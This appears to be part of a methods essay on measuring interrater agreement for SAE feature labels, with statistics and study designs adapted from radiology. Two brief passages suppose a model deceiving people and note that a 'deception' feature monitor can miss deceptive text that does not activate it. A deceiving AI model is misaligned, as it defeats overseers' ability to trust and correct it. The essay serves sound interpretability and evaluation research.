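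A reader who remembers a case can spoil the comparison, so researchers may leave a gap between the two sessions. In Howard's study, ten radiologists reread some of the mammograms after five months. Seven didn't realise they had seen any of them before, two recognised less than 3% of the films, and one claimed to recognise about 25%.

The analysis treats both readers and cases as samples because the conclusion should apply to other radiologists and other patients. Suppose R readers score C cases under both conditions, and D is the average difference between conditions. Its variance is:

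Var(D) = A/R + B/C + E/(RC)

A is the variance in how much different readers benefit, B is the variance in how much the change helps on different cases, and E is the remaining variance. Adding cases shrinks the last two terms but doesn't change A/R. A study of 10,000 cases with only three readers could therefore still give a misleading result if those three benefited unusually strongly. Calculations for the area under the ROC curve are more complicated, but they also have to account for the sampling of both readers and cases.

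This design would suit a comparison of two dashboard layouts because raters could judge the same features with each. Comparing two SAEs is harder, since they generally contain different features. One solution is to draw n features from each SAE and have all R raters judge all of them, without knowing which SAE they came from. If the two sets of features vary equally in clarity, the variance becomes:

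Var(D) = A/R + 2V_F/n + 2V_E/(nR)

V_F and V_E are again the variances of the feature effect and the remainder, and A is now the variance across raters in the difference they see between the SAEs. Suppose five raters score 100 features from each SAE as No, Maybe or Yes (0, 1 or 2), with V_F = V_E = 0.3 and A = 0.04. The standard error is about 0.12. Treating all 1,000 ratings as independent would give about 0.05, and a difference of 0.13, the size found in the Gated SAE study, would then look convincing even though it could easily be due to chance. With ten times as many features, the standard error would still be 0.09.

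Another solution is to use texts as the cases. For each of 100 randomly chosen tokens, raters could judge the most active feature from each SAE. Both SAEs would then be compared on the same texts, so the formula for paired cases would apply. But features that are often the most active would be sampled more, so the result would describe the features people are likely to meet in ordinary text rather than the average feature in each SAE.

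### Limits of the comparison with features

Radiologists have much more practice than most feature raters. Screening readers in England must examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year. In *Prostate MRI learning curves*, trainees improved fastest over their first 50 cases, when their agreement with the reference rose by about 24 to 30 percentage points. The two researchers in *From Input to Output* rated 40 features in total. Experience with SAEs may have helped them, but feature studies could still be measuring agreement among people who are learning the task.

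Arbitration also takes less work when most decisions are easy. The English readers disagreed on 6.4% of first screenings and 2.8% of later ones. In *From Input to Output*, the researchers disagreed on the type of connection for 30% of features, and a third person would have had to review all of those.

The biggest difference concerns the costs of mistakes. In screening, a miss can delay treatment for cancer, while a false alarm causes anxiety and unnecessary tests. If p is the probability of cancer, recalling a woman has the lower expected cost when:

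p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The probability of cancer that justifies a recall is about 5% if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and 50% if the two are equally bad. Radiologists may disagree about exactly how bad each error is, but they at least all want to find cancer without recalling too many healthy women.

Feature raters may have no such shared purpose. Suppose two raters both see a 30% chance that a feature represents deception. One is choosing features to monitor for signs of deception and includes it, because missing a relevant feature would be worse than monitoring an irrelevant one. The other is choosing examples for a paper and leaves it out, because making a false claim would be worse than omitting an example. Their different choices would lower an agreement coefficient, even though they interpret the evidence the same way.

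The best way to combine judgments also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose each of two raters catches 80% of bad labels and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. Rejecting a label when either rater objects would catch 96% of the bad labels but lose 19% of the good ones. Requiring both to object would lose 1% of the good labels but catch 64% of the bad ones. The first rule would suit someone who plans to edit a model using the labels, and the second might be enough for someone who wants only a rough guide to what an SAE contains.

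## How much agreement a claim needs and how to report it

A κ of 0.5 can be enough for one claim about features and far too low for another, even when both rest on the same ratings. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work on testing, notes that no definition of what counts as repeating a measurement is universally correct. Investigators choose which sources of inconsistency to treat as error, based mainly on how they will use the scores.

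### Three claims with different requirements

A paper claiming that one type of SAE has more interpretable features than another needs a repeatable difference between the two averages, but not repeatable verdicts on individual features. A rater's strictness cancels out if the same person judges both types blind, and random errors average out over many features. Low reliability therefore mainly increases the number of features the study needs. Take a scale of No, Maybe and Yes (0, 1 and 2) on which the features' true clarity has a variance of 0.3. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points, the study would need about 120 features per SAE if ratings were perfectly reliable, and about 235 if each feature got a single rating with a reliability of 0.5. These figures assume that every rater sees the same difference between the SAEs. If raters don't, the study also needs more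 raters, as in radiology's multi-reader designs. *Interrater Reliability for Multilevel Data* warns that unreliable ratings can bias estimates as well as reduce power. Random mistakes in yes-or-no verdicts, for example, shrink the measured gap between two SAEs.

Raters' strictness doesn't cancel out when a paper estimates the share of features that are interpretable. Suppose three raters judge large samples and accept 60%, 75% and 90% of features. Their average is 75%, but the 95% interval for the average among similar raters extends 37 percentage points either way, however many features they judge. With ten raters and the same spread, it would extend 11 points. κ is a poor guide to this problem because it can be low even when raters accept the same share. Two raters who each accept 75% of features could agree on as few as half of them, which would give a κ of −0.33. Their matching shares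 would then mean little, because they would have no common idea of which features are interpretable. A credible percentage therefore needs similar shares across raters, reasonable agreement on individual features, and some check that the raters aren't all too lenient.

A safety argument might depend on one particular feature meaning what its label says, as when a developer monitors a feature labelled "deception". Agreement across a whole sample reveals little about this feature, so several people need to judge it independently. Adding raters reduces the chance of error, but only to a limit. Suppose that of 100 labels, 80 are right, 15 are wrong in ways that raters can notice, and five are wrong in ways that the dashboard does not show, as with the "coffee" feature that also fired on "coffin". Each rater accepts 90% of the right labels, 30% of the noticeably wrong ones, and 90% of those with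 hidden faults, because these look right. A label that one rater accepts has an 11% chance of being wrong. If three raters all accept it, the chance falls to 6.5%, but no number of raters can bring it below 5.9%. Reducing it further requires new evidence, such as unusual texts or interventions on the feature.

The developer may also take an inactive feature as a sign that the model isn't deceiving anyone. The dangerous errors are then deceptive texts that don't activate the feature. Raters who see only activating texts can't find these errors, however well they agree.

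A single κ threshold would be too strict for some comparisons of SAEs and too lenient for many safety arguments. Simply Psychology's *Reliability In Psychology* notes that even "substantial" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale can be too low for some clinical decisions.

### How many raters

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k raters, Rₖ, from the reliability of one rater, R₁:

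Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

Solving for k gives the number of raters needed to reach a target:

k = Rₖ(1 − R₁) / (R₁(1 − Rₖ))

If one rater has a reliability of 0.5, reaching 0.8 takes (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.2) = 4 raters. For the face network in Chouman and colleagues' study, where R₁ was 0.066, it takes (0.8 × 0.934) / (0.066 × 0.2) = 56.6, which rounds up to the 57 raters mentioned earlier.

| Reliability of one rater | Raters needed for 0.80 | Raters needed for 0.90 |
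|---|---|---|
| 0.066 | 57 | 128 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 4 |

Few teams could recruit 57 people to judge every item, so a result like this is a reason to change the task. If a clearer question raised the reliability of one rater from 0.3 to 0.5, each feature would need six fewer raters. The formula also assumes that raters make independent errors, and averaging doesn't remove errors they share.

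### How many features

The number of features determines how precisely a study can estimate κ. A simple approximation for its standard error is:

SE(κ) ≈ √(pₐ(1 − pₐ)/n) / (1 − pₑ)

where n is the number of features that both raters judged, and pₐ and pₑ are the observed and expected agreement. In *From Input to Output*, two researchers agreed on the type of connection for 70% of 40 features, with a κ of 0.576 and an expected agreement of 0.29. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/40) / 0.71 = 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.78. On the Landis and Koch scale, that is anywhere from "fair" to "substantial". With 200 features and the same agreement, it would run from about 0.49 to 0.67. An interval of 0.1 either way would take about 160 features.

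A sample needs to be much larger when one answer is rare. In the two earlier samples of 100 features with 90% agreement, the interval extends about 0.12 either way for the even mix and about 0.33 for the mostly good labels. The mostly good labels would need nearly 800 features to match the precision of the even mix.

The approximation treats expected agreement as known and can give impossible values. For the pass-or-fail judgments in *From Input to Output*, the upper limit of its interval is 1.02, but κ cannot exceed 1. A bootstrap avoids this. The researcher draws features at random from the sample, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then recalculates κ. The researcher repeats this a few thousand times, and the interval is the middle 95% of the results.

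The same procedure can compare two coefficients from the same features. The κ for pass or fail was 0.25 higher than the κ for the type of connection. If the two estimates were independent, this difference would have a standard error of about 0.14, so part of this fairly large gap could be due to chance.

### More raters or more features

Studies of language systems give conflicting advice on whether to use a fixed number of ratings to cover more items or to rate each item more times. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that using fewer items, with as many as 100 responses each, can make comparisons between models more reproducible.

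The two results probably differ because the studies measured different things. A ranking requires only an average for each system, and a wider range of documents improves that average. Comparing a model's answers with people's answers item by item requires an accurate estimate of opinion on each item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item also rose when the analysis accounted for each rater's consistent habits across items, from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

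The next table applies this reasoning to an estimate of the share of interpretable features, with a budget of 600 judgments. It assumes that raters' personal acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that V_F and V_E are both 0.1.

| Plan | Different features | Standard error of the share | Measures agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters, 300 features each, no overlap | 600 | 7.3 points | No |
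| Two raters, the same 300 features | 300 | 7.4 points | Yes |
| Six raters, 100 features each, no overlap | 600 | 4.5 points | No |
| Six raters, 100 features each, two raters per feature | 300 | 4.7 points | Yes |
| Six raters, the same 100 features | 100 | 5.3 points | Yes |

Going from two raters to six improves the estimate far more than doubling the number of features. Having two people judge each feature barely reduces precision, and the team couldn't measure agreement without it. In a blind comparison of two SAEs, the raters' strictness cancels out, so extra features become more valuable. When a safety argument involves a single feature, all the ratings should go to that feature.

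### A worked study

Suppose a team wants to know what share of an SAE's machine-written labels are accurate, and which features people interpret differently. It recruits six raters, three from the team and three from outside, and assigns each of 300 features to two of them.

The team needs to settle this plan before collecting any ratings. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* describes a study whose investigators wanted to measure agreement at the end, when they could no longer do so with their data.

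**Codebook.** The raters first practise on about 20 features that won't appear in the main study, and discuss their disagreements. The team uses these discussions to write a codebook with rules and example features. It might specify how many weakly activating texts a label has to fit and when a label is too broad. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) developed a codebook for reviewing research papers in a similar way in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, over four rounds of five papers each, and then trained other annotators for three weeks. For features, the codebook should also tell raters to check for patterns in spelling and grammar, because one of Kim and colleagues' experts found these easier to overlook than patterns in meaning. All three of their experts had trouble choosing among three causes of failure. Two binary questions could help, first whether the SAE or the explainer is at fault,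 and then what the explainer missed. The team stops changing the codebook when the main study begins.

The team divides the SAE's features into three groups by how often they fire, and divides each group in two by expected difficulty. It might expect a feature to be difficult if several language models explain it differently. It then draws 50 features at random from each of the six groups. Difficult features are overrepresented in this sample, so the team has to weight the results. If raters accept 90% of easy labels and 50% of difficult ones, the unweighted acceptance rate is 70%. If a fifth of the SAE's features are difficult, the correct rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%.

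*Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* describes the same approach with 20 groups of biopsies. Three experts also rated how difficult each case was, and the researchers used these ratings to spread hard cases evenly over four test sets. The feature team can similarly give each pair of raters an equal share of the difficult features.

**Controls.** All six raters also judge 30 control items, without knowing which they are. Ten are simple features with labels that the team has tested thoroughly. Ten are real features with slightly wrong labels, such as "cancellation" for a feature about postponement. The other ten are fake dashboards that mix texts from unrelated features. If raters accept a share s of the good labels and a share u of the bad ones, the team can correct the share they accept in the main sample, a:

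corrected share = (a − u) / (s − u)

With a = 80%, s = 95% and u = 40%, the corrected share is 73%. If the bad labels used as controls were obviously wrong, the raters would look more accurate than they are, so these labels need to be about as plausible as real mistakes.

Each rater works alone and sees the features in random order. The dashboard shows texts from the feature's whole activation range and the words the feature promotes, but no machine-written label or score. The rater writes a label, rates how clear the feature is, and predicts which of six new texts activate it. The software saves these answers before it reveals the machine's label, which the rater then accepts or rejects. The predictions can be checked against the network's actual activations.

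At least a month later, each rater judges 30 of their features again, mixed with new ones to make the repeats less noticeable. The 180 repeats would be enough to estimate a self-agreement rate of 80% to within about six percentage points. If raters agree with a colleague on 75% of features and with themselves on 77%, most disagreement comes from borderline cases and passing mistakes. If they instead agree with themselves on 95%, most of it comes from stable differences in interpretation, which a clearer codebook might resolve.

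**Arbitration.** If the pairs agree on 80% of features, the other 60 go to a third rater, who judges them in the same way before seeing the earlier answers. The third rater also gets 30 features on which the pairs agreed, because two people can make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues suggest sending only borderline features to additional experts and recording the decisions in a shared codebook. Where competing labels predict different activations, the team tests the feature on suitable texts instead of taking a vote. The team calculates agreement from the original ratings only, because ratings agree by design after arbitration.

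Each rater makes about 160 judgments, which would take eight hours at three minutes each. With 300 features rated twice, the team could estimate κ to within about 0.1 if the two answers are reasonably balanced.

### What to report

Eight specialists published the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) in 2011 because medical papers often left out details that readers needed. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021) lists the 15 items in the order of a research paper:

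- The title or abstract identifies the work as a study of reliability or agreement.
- The introduction describes the measuring instrument, the subjects, the raters and what is already known.
- The methods section explains the sample size, the sampling, the rating process, whether raters worked independently, and the statistics.
- The results section gives the actual numbers of raters, subjects and repeated ratings, the characteristics of the raters and subjects, and estimates with their uncertainty.
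- The discussion covers practical relevance, and detailed results are available separately if possible.

In a feature study, the subjects are the features, and the instrument is the dashboard plus the question raters answer. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* also recommends describing the population the cases came from and explaining how the researchers set the reference diagnosis.

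*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) is a longer form for studies in which people evaluate language systems. It covers some things that GRRAS leaves out, such as whether the evaluators include the authors or people they know, the exact wording of the question, and how the researchers turned raw answers into final scores. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), which recommends publishing a study's plan in advance, notes that researchers can fill in most of the datasheet before they start.

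The following list adapts both documents to feature studies and adds what they lack.

| Topic | What a feature study should report | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Model, layer and SAE; excluded features; sampling groups and weights | Both |
| Raters | Number, experience and training | Both |
| Ties to the authors | Whether raters are authors, colleagues or strangers | Datasheet |
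| Dashboard | A screenshot; number of texts and their activation levels; when labels and scores become visible | Both, adapted |
| Question | Exact wording, scale and codebook; whether raters could answer "unsure" | Datasheet, adapted |
| Blinding | What raters knew about the SAE and about each other's answers | GRRAS |
| Overlap | Ratings per feature; number of features with two or more; time before repeats | GRRAS, adapted |
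| Answer distribution | How often each rater gave each answer; counts for each combination of answers | Added |
| Agreement | Percent agreement and at least one chance-corrected coefficient, with weights and intervals | GRRAS, extended |
| Disagreements | Who settled them and how; how many labels changed | Datasheet, extended |
| Raw ratings | Every original answer and label, with an anonymous code for each rater | GRRAS, extended |

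The answer distribution is on the list because of the prevalence problem.

Researchers in a neighbouring field often omit much of this information. Mei and colleagues reviewed 284 papers in which people evaluated long texts written by language systems. Only 51% of the papers that reported using more than one annotator also reported agreement. About 30% of all the papers explained how the researchers resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote. Only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals, and none used a power calculation to choose the sample size. Mei and colleagues counted any information at all as reporting, so these figures overstate how thorough the reporting was.

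Mei and colleagues' own paper shows why raw ratings are useful. Their methods section gives 81% agreement and a κ of 0.51 for yes-or-no questions, but their model paragraph for other authors gives 73% and 0.54 for the same annotation work. A reader with the individual ratings from the training round could work out which figures are correct.

GRRAS is under revision. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026) plan to review criticisms and newer methods in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, to prepare for an updated version called GRRAS-COSMIN. Their review excludes data on the reliability of automated systems, so the update may offer little guidance on using language models as raters. Feature studies that use language models this way should also report the model's version, its prompt, and how much its answers vary between runs.

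### Easy agreement and useful disagreement

If journals or reviewers demanded high agreement, researchers could achieve it by making the judgments less informative. Raters will agree more readily that a feature is about "time" than that it is about "postponement". Researchers can also merge categories or drop difficult features. Some of the papers Mei and colleagues reviewed kept only items on which all annotators agreed, which guarantees perfect agreement in the final dataset.

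Testing labels against the network is a good defence against vagueness. *From Input to Output* scores each label in two ways. Activation coverage, A, is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature. Boundary rejection, B, is the share of similar texts just outside the label that leave it inactive. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2AB / (A + B)

Suppose the invented "postponement" feature has the label "time". Texts about clocks and birthdays fit this label but don't activate the feature, so A might be 0.2. Even if B is 1, the score is only 0.33. A label that is too narrow, such as "postponed court hearings", might have an A of 1 but a B of 0.3, because postponed football matches also activate the feature. The score would then be 0.46. If a team reports these scores next to its agreement figures, readers can see when a label with a high κ is too vague.

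Researchers can fix the problem with coarse categories by choosing them before seeing the ratings and, as in pathology, merging only fine categories that lead to the same decision. Reporting agreement for both the fine and the coarse categories lets readers see how merging affects it.

Another objection is that disagreement may reveal something about the feature, so pushing raters towards consensus would destroy information. This is in line with Chew and colleagues' advice to keep stable differences of interpretation. If raters split between "postponement" and "lateness", for example, the feature could have two meanings or a broader one that neither label captures.

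This is a good reason to keep the original labels, but a single split between two raters is weak evidence of ambiguity. Two raters who each make independent mistakes on 10% of features will split on 18% of them even if every feature is clear. With six such raters, mistakes alone would produce an even split on only about 1.5% of features. A team that suspects ambiguity should collect more ratings of the feature and check whether the raters give the same answers when asked again later.

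If the split persists, the team can use the earlier test with texts that fit only one of the labels. A feature that fires on both postponements and late arrivals probably needs a broader label or two separate ones. If the labels predict the same activations, a study estimating the share of interpretable features can put the feature in a separate category for those with more than one reasonable interpretation. Relying on either label in a safety argument would be unwise unless the argument holds under both.
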